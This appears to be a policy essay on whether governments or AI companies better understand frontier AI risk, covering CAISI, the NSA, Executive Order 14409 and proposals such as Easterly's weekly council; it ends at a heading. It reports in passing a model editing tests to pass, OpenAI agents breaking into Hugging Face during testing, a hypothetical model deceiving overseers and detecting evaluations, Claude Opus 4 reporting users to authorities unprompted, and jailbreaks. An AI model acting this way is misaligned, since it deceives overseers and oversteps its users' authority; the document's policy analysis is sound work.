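# Government intelligence capacity on frontier AI compared with private-sector safety research

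## What companies, intelligence agencies and testing institutes each do about AI risk

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models. This is unusual for a technology so important to national security. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of a Pentagon research agency. Private companies, by contrast, have led AI since deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) became the dominant approach, as Egan, Michaels and Withers point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

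The people who know a new model best usually work for the company that sells it. Governments have intelligence agencies, whose job is to warn of threats, and a few governments have also set up institutes that test AI models. Many observers think the companies still do more than the state to understand the risks. Whether they are right depends on what these organisations do and on exactly what is being claimed.

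### Safety research

Safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do. The harm may come from people who misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks, or from a model that acts against its makers' intent.

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its makers want. If a coding model edits a software test that it cannot pass, for example, alignment researchers would look for the part of its training that produced the habit and retrain the model to report the failure instead. CNAS (2026) judged in July that the field was still immature, closer to a science that depends on new discoveries than to engineering work that firms can quickly scale up.

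Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model as well as the text it produces. They might look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies false answers, so they could flag a false answer even when it reads convincingly.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that by 2025 frontier models were outperforming 94 per cent of the experts tested on a virology benchmark. She adds that the benchmark measures knowledge and does not show that a model could help anyone make a weapon.

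Safeguards are barriers around a model that already has a dangerous ability, such as filters that block certain requests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is very good at hacking, so the company gave cyber defenders controlled access to it and made a separate version with safeguards, called Fable 5.

Once a model is in use, companies also monitor what customers do with it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model for a spying campaign against roughly thirty targets. Nguyen writes in *Scaling Intelligence* that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

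Outsiders can evaluate a model more easily than they can do interpretability research or monitoring, because anyone with access to a model can run an evaluation on it. Interpretability research requires the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), and monitoring requires records of what customers typed. The developer normally holds both, although anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model.

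### Collection, analysis, warning and counter-intelligence

An intelligence agency collects information about threats, analyses it and reports to decision-makers. *What is Intelligence?*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists six sources for American agencies, including intercepted signals, imagery, human informants and publicly available material. In a repeating cycle, officials set the questions, collectors gather material, and specialists process and analyse it. The results go to the president, the heads of departments, senior commanders and Congress.

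Warnings are a distinct intelligence product. The Central Intelligence Agency's archived public page *What is intelligence* describes them as notice to policymakers of urgent matters that may need immediate attention. On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes, an alliance of the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued such a warning about AI, saying that models capable of major cyberattacks were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, CNN). A former intelligence official, writing in The Cipher Brief (*When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*), could not recall another joint public warning from the five. The article also says that outside experts did not think the models were a wholly new kind of threat, and that the agencies recommended the familiar remedy of patching faster and controlling access.

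Counter-intelligence means protecting secrets from foreign spies. In one example from October 2026, prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings, some of them about its dealings with government. These are still allegations. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to catch up with American AI.

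The CIA page also lists scientific and technical intelligence, which it defines as information on foreign technologies. That definition fits foreign weapons better than AI models developed in the United States. ODNI's general definition is wider and includes information from inside the United States, so it does not exclude American AI companies. But the six sources are ways of learning about people, places and objects, and none of them consists of running a model to see what it can do.

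### Using AI, spying on foreign AI and judging the danger of AI

Talk of "AI and intelligence" can refer to three quite different activities.

Intelligence agencies use AI to do their own work. Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), a brief by the political scientist Amy Zegart, argued that American agencies risked failure if they could not adopt AI. Two years later, *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, listed tasks a language model could take on, such as spotting anomalies in large datasets and writing first drafts of assessments.

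Agencies also spy on foreign AI programmes. In its 2026 annual threat assessment, the American intelligence community found that China was using its large talent pool, data and government money to drive AI adoption at scale (Defense One, 2026).

Assessing the danger of AI systems themselves is a separate task. It means working out what harm a particular model could do, whether through misuse or without anyone intending it, regardless of who built the model.

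Companies, intelligence agencies and testing institutes all appear in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. It orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collection on foreign AI. It also calls for a joint strategy on AI risk and standard testing methods. The strategy and testing provisions mostly concern the reliability and security of systems that the national security agencies use, a narrower matter than the danger a model poses to the public. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memo as an effort to speed up government use of AI while protecting the systems from theft and manipulation.

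Evidence that an agency uses AI doesn't show that it studies AI risk. An agency can give every analyst a chatbot without learning whether the model behind it could help a terrorist. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* reports that American intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's newest models and that Anthropic's staff work with the National Security Agency. That is a close relationship, but it doesn't by itself show whether the agencies were studying the models as a danger or trying them out as tools.

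### Who does what

The US intelligence community has 18 members, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community*. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them. Jay Clayton, the director as of October 2026, also leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which first met that month. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), intercepts foreign signals and protects classified networks. Its AI Security Center works with companies to keep their models from being stolen or copied.

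The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It used to be the US AI Safety Institute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government and studies their risks. Private evaluators work outside both government and the developers. The best known is METR, which CNAS's *The White House’s Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026) describes as an independent AI evaluation organisation. A private evaluator can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

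In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for protecting critical infrastructure from hackers, all help design the process. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

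The order has two large limits. Developers take part voluntarily, and the text expressly rules out reading it as authorizing a licensing scheme. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that evaded human control, would not become a covered model for that reason.

### Three forms of one claim

The view that companies are ahead of the government has a wide range of supporters. Egan and colleagues write that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government is "playing catch-up". Lorrie King, an official in the White House cyber office, said in May 2026 that American companies' "capabilities, ingenuity, and insight often outpace governments" (MeriTalk, *Federal Officials*). A month later Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired a House hearing on AI security, said that the federal government could not be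 the last to understand what the models can do (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Mahmood (2026), from the conservative America First Policy Institute, judged the government not fully prepared and partly blamed pay caps and slow hiring (*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*).

These are judgements by informed people, and none of them is a measurement. Egan and colleagues want more money for CAISI, which gives them a reason to stress the gap. King's remark perhaps counts for more, since officials do not often play down their own side, though she was courting industry when she made it. They also speak of "government" as a whole, when the gap might be wide at an intelligence agency and narrower at a testing institute. And being ahead could mean at least three things:

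1. Companies produce more safety research than governments. This is a matter of counting people, money, computing power and results.
2. Companies learn of dangers before governments do. Here the evidence is dates: who knew of a given ability or incident, and when.
3. Governments could not judge the danger without the companies' help. To test this, take away the access, documents and staff time that companies provide, and see what a government could still establish.

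A company may do a great deal of safety research and still be slow to notice a danger it created. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The agents had taken more than 17,000 actions by the time Hugging Face had the break-in under control. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, recounts in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that OpenAI needed several days to work out that the intruders were its own agents. The incident is weaker evidence that governments learn of such dangers first, because another company caught the intrusion.

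Whether a government needs a developer's permission to test a model depends on whether the model's weights are public, not on how much safety research the government publishes. A government laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anybody. To examine a model before its release, it would need the developer's permission even if the government published more safety research than all the companies together.

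Companies also depend on the government for knowledge of who might misuse their models. How dangerous a model is depends partly on what it can do and partly on who would use it, for what, and with what other resources. Companies are better placed to know what the model can do, but much of the knowledge about hostile states and terrorists is classified, and Hersman expects it to remain so. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the government should share its intelligence and security expertise with developers for this reason.

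The dispute over Mythos 5 showed how hard it can be to reconcile what governments and companies know about AI risk. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works only in limited circumstances. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. According to Hersman, they had no shared factual basis or standard process and made up the rules as they went. The government had formed a judgement that Anthropic disputed, but this doesn't show that it could have done so unaided, since its agencies had been given early access to Anthropic's models.

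There are three views on who should do the monitoring. Egan and colleagues want a civilian testing body, CAISI, to lead on AI risk across the federal government. Others favor the security and intelligence agencies. Easterly proposes a weekly council at which the agencies' top officials would meet the companies' technical leaders and produce a classified assessment. The third view is that the companies should do most of the work, with private evaluators checking them. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a framework that relies on private assessors, suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster because there are only about five frontier developers.

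## The view that governments need civilian experts of their own

Supporters of a civilian body for AI risk want public employees to test AI models themselves and publish what they find, much as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The comparison comes from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 story about the troubles of CAISI, the closest thing the US has to such a body.

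Much of the writing supporting this view shows that a government needs its own technical staff. But an intelligence agency can hire engineers too, so the case for civilians who publish needs a further argument.

### From testing products to inspecting companies

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wrote in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that officials had been caught off guard by facial recognition, deepfakes and recommendation systems that drew people towards extremism. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They thought governments could have avoided the surprise by following the research, which had been under way for well over a decade, mostly in the open. Instead, officials called in experts when a problem came up, which the two considered too slow.

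Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI systems repeatedly. A single test might show how well a system finds flaws in software. Repeated tests of many systems could show that tools for attacking networks were improving faster than tools for defending them, in time for a government to fund better network defenses.

Their best evidence is earlier work by a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems from five companies worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant differences between demographic groups, and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. This was a fairly easy case,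 though, because the products already existed and everyone could agree that matching a face to the wrong person was an error.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such work, surprised policymakers would make "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed" laws, and industry would pay for measurement that suited its own interests. The government's sudden move against Mythos 5 in June 2026 closely resembles the first prediction, though it was an executive decision, not a law. But the United States had had a testing body for two and a half years by then, so having testers doesn't stop a government from improvising.

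Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal also limited governments to seeing what an ordinary customer of a company could see, and this limit matters more now. That access is enough for facial recognition software, but it would not have shown officials the OpenAI test behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Later authors asked for more access. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used a method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. They described three plausible crises and asked whether the federal government would notice each one and be able to respond. The crises were an AI system escaping human control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and a user getting past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

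In the loss-of-control story, a company's previous model had made its AI research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new model could make it ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model can nearly deceive the scientists overseeing it. It can also tell when it is being tested, so the scientists are unsure how far to trust their results. The managers put it to work on AI research anyway, because they fear a less careful rival will build something similar. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials in Washington have heard of the danger but consider it less pressing than China or the misuse of AI.

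All of this happens before the public can use the model. Wasil and colleagues therefore want a government agency to interview AI company employees regularly, and they want a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. They would also station auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. A dedicated emergency unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers, and regular drills would test the emergency plans.

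The story is invented and rests on assumptions that Wasil and colleagues defend only as plausible, such as that developers may fail to control the goals of their AI agents, so it is not evidence of how likely a crisis is. But it does show that a worried employee may have nobody to call, which would be a problem even if the more dramatic events never happened. A hotline is also a cheap precaution.

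Egan and colleagues turned these concerns into a plan for the federal government in November 2025. They want it to build three capacities:

- Situational awareness is the ability to find out what new models can do and what that means for national security.
- Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when the facts change.
- Incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong, and to learn from it.

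Each is meant to help the others. If testers see early that models are becoming useful to people who want to build biological weapons, officials have time to strengthen biodefense, which takes far longer than updating a model. An investigation after an incident can show the testers what they missed.

CAISI would take the lead, and other agencies would keep their own specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons. Egan and colleagues would leave testing voluntary for now, but they want CAISI and the White House science office to have a plan ready to make it compulsory if the companies stop cooperating.

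They add a good reason to test American models in particular. Once a frontier model can do something, cheaper, foreign and open-weight models can usually do it soon afterwards. Testing an unreleased American model therefore also forecasts what people beyond the reach of American law will be able to do.

The most urgent version of the case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that decided to halt or slow AI development would still be able to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors could find the data centers where companies train such models, but not every machine that could run a stolen copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that all copies of a model have been deleted. So a government that wants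 to prevent a dangerous model has to act before anyone trains it.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction would take anywhere from just under fourteen months to a little over four years. Such a wide range makes planning hard, and Barnett accepts that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. He wants governments to act early and to require companies to report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of chips.

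Barnett does not call for a civilian testing body, and an intelligence agency could receive these reports just as well. He also concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that it is hard to turn a test score into a level of risk. A testing body meant to announce when the danger has arrived could therefore work carefully and still miss it. His argument supports seeing inside the companies early more than it supports waiting for their test scores.

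### What the argument depends on

Supporters of a civilian body argue that companies have reasons to understate risk, that expertise takes years to build, and that lawmakers need independent information.

Egan and colleagues give examples of the first. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on what its models could do. About a year later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the company to liability or regulation.

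A company that tests its models and discloses the results can also draw criticism that its rivals avoid. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or to journalists when test prompts encouraged it to take initiative. Critics attacked the company, and researchers then found that several rival models sometimes behaved the same way.

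Still, Anthropic published the finding, and companies do not always try to avoid government testers. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP. Companies do face the pressure the premise describes, but that doesn't show that they usually give in to it.

The government already has some relevant expertise. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has helped Anthropic assess nuclear risks from its models since early 2024. But the government lacks people who understand AI as well as its weapons scientists understand weapons. Whittlestone and Clark argue that doing the measurement in-house would train such people, who could then advise other departments and make the government less dependent on contractors. This is a reason to start soon, but it does little to show which agency should employ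 them.

The need for independent facts is the strongest reason for governments to have their own experts. It holds even if the companies are honest, because a legislator who has only a company's word cannot tell whether the company is honest. This need also best explains why the experts should be civilians. Members of Congress can't openly debate a bill using findings they aren't allowed to cite, and outside scientists can't find the mistakes in a secret test.

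Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing AI agents in the real world. When an agent books a flight, for example, a test may check only whether the final booking is correct and miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. A public body could publish a better method and let others criticise it.

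Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. An agency that looks only for weapons risks, for example, has no particular reason to check whether a model discriminates against loan applicants.

However, Egan and colleagues accept that the government needs classified data to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks thoroughly, so a civilian body would have to keep some of its most important findings secret, like any intelligence agency. The case for publishing is much stronger for testing methods and general results than for the details of how a model could help someone build a weapon.

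### CAISI as a test of the view

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the institute test their models before release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the center would still evaluate models and serve as the government's main contact for the industry. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that the center's new mandate included leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and working closely with the intelligence community.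 The center could also test models in classified settings through the multi-agency TRAINS taskforce.

The testers soon proved useful to the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts, summarized by Egan and colleagues, of their work with CAISI and its British counterpart. Both companies said the government teams had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks. Anthropic added that the teams had helped improve its wider security and its monitoring of risks. The companies had an interest in looking cooperative, but they were also admitting to weaknesses in their own products.

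In the same month, CAISI published a comparison of leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, were more vulnerable to certain attacks and repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The study shows that CAISI could test a foreign company's models and publish the results. Publishing something unwelcome to the administration would have been a harder test, and the study doesn't show that CAISI could do that.

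Access was uneven at first. In November 2025 Egan and colleagues noted that the latest documents from Google and xAI did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government, although xAI had signed an agreement under Biden. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations in all. This is a good record for a small office that cannot compel anyone, and it counts against the idea that companies will give access only to an agency with legal powers.

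CAISI had much more trouble with its own government. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

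In June, between the two departures, the center was ordered to stop publishing. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports had suddenly stopped. The order hurt the case for civilian experts more than the changes of director did, because a civilian tester's main advantage over an intelligence agency is that it can inform the public, which it can still do under an acting head.

Control then began to move towards the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center. A White House official attributed the planned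 move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent director, and its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matched an order President Trump had signed in late September, telling departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

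Meanwhile the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, is working on questions that Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to lead on. It has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

### Whether a small civilian unit can avoid being sidelined

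Critics of the civilian view can point out that CAISI receives $10 million a year and has no legal powers. Companies can withhold their models from it, and the president's appointees can replace its director or silence it. Executive Order 14409 left CAISI's parent department with only a consulting role.

Even some politicians who want compulsory testing would give the central job to the NSA rather than a civilian agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November 2026. The bill would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA for review, and they would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

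Supporters can reply that voluntary testing lacks legal power whoever does it. The NSA also depends on the companies' consent under the June executive order. If Congress can make developers hand their models to the NSA, it can make them hand the same models to CAISI. This reply seems right as far as companies are concerned, but it does not help with a president who dislikes what the testers find.

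Supporters look to Congress for that. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could then no longer redesign the center just by issuing a press release. But a law that only established and funded the center would not have protected the director who lasted a few days, or kept the reports coming out. Congress would also have to require publication and limit the grounds for dismissing a director.

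Some people were more optimistic about the move to the White House, telling AP that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Whittlestone and Clark wanted close contact between the people who measure AI and the people who make policy, since test results are no use if officials ignore them. Critics fear that the White House could have findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Regular publication would help protect against that, because outsiders could compare the results with their own tests. CAISI isn't currently publishing, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

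The politics may change in January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that members of both parties support safety rules for frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. The new Congress could demand CAISI's unpublished reports well before it could pass a law to protect the center. Rebuilding the staff might take longer, since AP reports that people have been leaving.

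## The view that security and intelligence agencies should lead

People who want the security and intelligence agencies to lead on AI risk think that governments can't judge the danger from model testing alone. A civilian tester can establish whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen, but intelligence agencies have to find out whether anyone dangerous is trying to grow one, and much of what they learn will be secret.

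They can also point out that staff at these agencies have already passed security checks and work on closed networks, and that the NSA has decades of experience breaking into foreign systems and protecting American ones. Security matters here because an unreleased model is worth stealing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* argues that giving the whole government early access would expose new models to theft and slow down procurement, so only vetted teams with cyber, intelligence, defense or infrastructure duties should get it. The proposal is mainly about equipping network defenders, but the risk of theft is the same when an agency only wants to test a model.

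### Preparing for what enemies might do

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, makes the most detailed case for treating AI risk as a problem of intelligence and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is one of its four authors.

Proponents of this view observe that by late 2024, "AI safety" had come to mean checking whether companies' products were safe. They want governments to also prepare for what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced models, including models that a hostile state trains for the purpose. A company won't learn much about a hostile state's models by testing its own chatbot, because the state may use military or criminal data that no company has and a design that no company would sell. Companies also have little reason to study such models, since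 the work is unlikely to make money, and they lack the secret intelligence to do it well.

Zelikow and colleagues think governments may have to build harmful AI models themselves, with help from the companies and under very tight security. They compare this with vaccine research, where scientists handle and sometimes create dangerous pathogens to learn how to stop them.

Building such models could also teach intelligence agencies what to look for. Suppose government researchers found that a model became good at attacking power grids only after they trained it on the logs of industrial control systems. The agencies could then watch for anyone collecting those logs, which they would not have known to do without the experiment.

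The obvious danger is theft of the government's harmful model. Zelikow and colleagues want the state to regulate this work as it regulates research on the most extreme biohazards. They also cite researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, who doubt that the highest level of protection is feasible without significant government help. That is a good reason for the state to help secure dangerous models but a weaker reason to train new ones, because an enemy's model might develop quite differently. If it did, the researchers would have created a second dangerous model while learning little about the enemy's.

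Zelikow and three colleagues want a large security effort, but they don't ask for the intelligence agencies to run it. In 2024 the American and British governments had given civilian institutes the lead and were connecting them to the intelligence agencies. Zelikow and colleagues were "reluctant to second-guess" this choice, and their paper contains several reasons to keep it. The best AI researchers come from many countries, and enough of them have to believe that their work protects more than one nation. American rules on military technology make it hard to share such work even with allies. A civilian institute also considers a wider range of concerns, which may help to keep political support in the countries taking part.

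They also thought that the body evaluating these threats should not regulate the industry. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would partly combine the two roles by giving the NSA a say over releases. They saw no prospect of public institutions matching private companies' money, staff and knowledge, so they expected the companies to do most of the work. Their argument shows why the security agencies have to take part, but it leaves open who should be in charge.

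### A weekly council

Jen Easterly argues that the agencies should lead because they have experience with warnings, including ones they missed. In the summer of 2001, American officials had a memo about suspicious students at flight schools in Arizona, intelligence that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and a stream of classified reports of an imminent plot. Nobody put these together in a way that made the government act. In her August article in the Oman Observer, Easterly sees the same danger in the AI incidents of summer 2026, since none did serious harm and each is easy to dismiss.

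The weekly council Easterly proposes would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities in both proprietary and open-weight models, alongside intelligence on developers in China and elsewhere. Its members would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signals is, and what the government should do now if it were true. Their classified assessment would give the evidence for and against each scenario, gaps in their knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more government testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She thinks this would not require a new agency or law.

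The single official is probably the best part of the plan. A committee can note a warning and move on, but if one named person receives it every week, everyone knows who failed to act. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, also asked for clear accountability, to protect critical infrastructure. Without clear accountability, the job falls to whoever is worried. In April 2026, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent personally questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about model security before the release of Mythos. Vance's office has no formal duties under either of the main AI security documents President Trump signed in June.

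Easterly's precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA ran during her time there. Technology companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and officials used it to share sensitive information about threats and plan their defenses. She calls it imperfect, but says it proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government brings them together. However, she is judging her own program, and it is easier for companies to share information about a common enemy than to disclose faults in their own products to rivals.

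Her examples of ignored warnings are also selective. They include the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, but no warnings that came to nothing, so they can't show how often a council that looks for the most dangerous scenario every week would raise a false alarm. Officials who receive fifty worst-case scenarios a year may stop reading them. Setting out the evidence against each scenario would help, as would keeping a public or at least an internal record of which warnings turned out to be right.

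The council could also combine only the signals that reached it. OpenAI didn't know for several days that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it would have had nothing to report during that time. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, but it isn't a frontier developer and might not have had a seat on the council.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In one area, cyberattacks, the administration has already given the security agencies the leading role. Trump was due to sign an order in May that would have asked companies to submit new models for review before release. He called it off hours beforehand, worried that it would hamstring the industry, and in June he signed a similar order with a shorter review, as Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, recounts. This second order is Executive Order 14409, and under the White House text the procedure works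 as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the tests, which are classified and measure "advanced cyber capabilities". They had 60 days, until 1 August.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department advises on the design of the tests, but the text does not name it among those the director consults on the threshold.
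3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government has to guard the developer's secrets and accept limits on how it uses the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

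The framework sets a maximum of thirty days, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. The period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which would normally be some time before the public does.

The order includes no step for handling a bad result and gives officials no power to delay or block a release. If the NSA found that a model could break into most of the country's banks, officials could share the assessment with the developer, ask it to wait, and spend the remaining days warning the banks. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, which would help officials use that time, in which the government and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. By early August the administration had launched what appears to be this body, under the name GOLD EAGLE, although its terms were still unsettled, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

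The order prevents officials from using its section on frontier models as the legal basis for a licence, a permit or any other compulsory clearance. That is narrower than a ban on compulsory licensing, which is how people often describe it. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, and Congress can still create a licence. The government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only ten days after Trump signed the order. Nothing in the order authorized that, so officials must have relied on some other law or on pressure.

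The government may have further powers it has not used. Zelikow and colleagues point to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. They read it as already giving him broad authority to find out what any AI company is doing and, if he chooses, to make companies take part in defense work. A company might well contest that reading in court, but if it is right, testing is voluntary by the administration's choice.

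Easterly welcomed the order as a first step but doubted that a voluntary scheme could work when it mattered most. A company has the strongest reason to skip the tests when a rival is about to release something better. The next president could also revoke the order. She asked Congress to set lasting obligations for only the most advanced models, much as it already controls access to certain pathogens, chemicals and nuclear materials.

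Some members of Congress want to go further than the June order, which does not give a security department the power to act on a bad result. A bill called the Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order corrective action after an AI incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, according to a September summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

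The order doesn't mention open-weight models, and its procedure suits them badly. A developer can give a closed model to the government first, then to trusted partners such as selected banks, and then to everyone. Publishing a model's parameters gives everyone access at once, including hackers. An American company could still volunteer an open-weight model for testing before publication, but a Chinese company has no reason to. Zelikow and colleagues think independent testing before release matters even more for these models, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. They would presume against releasing a frontier model's parameters before an independent evaluation.

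The framework's details might address this problem, but the public can't check whether they do. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August and that the administration does not plan to publish it.

Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency can already download any open-weight model, so the remark suggests that it lacks access to some closed models and that its role under the order still depends on persuasion, much as CAISI's does.

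### The Super Intelligence Force

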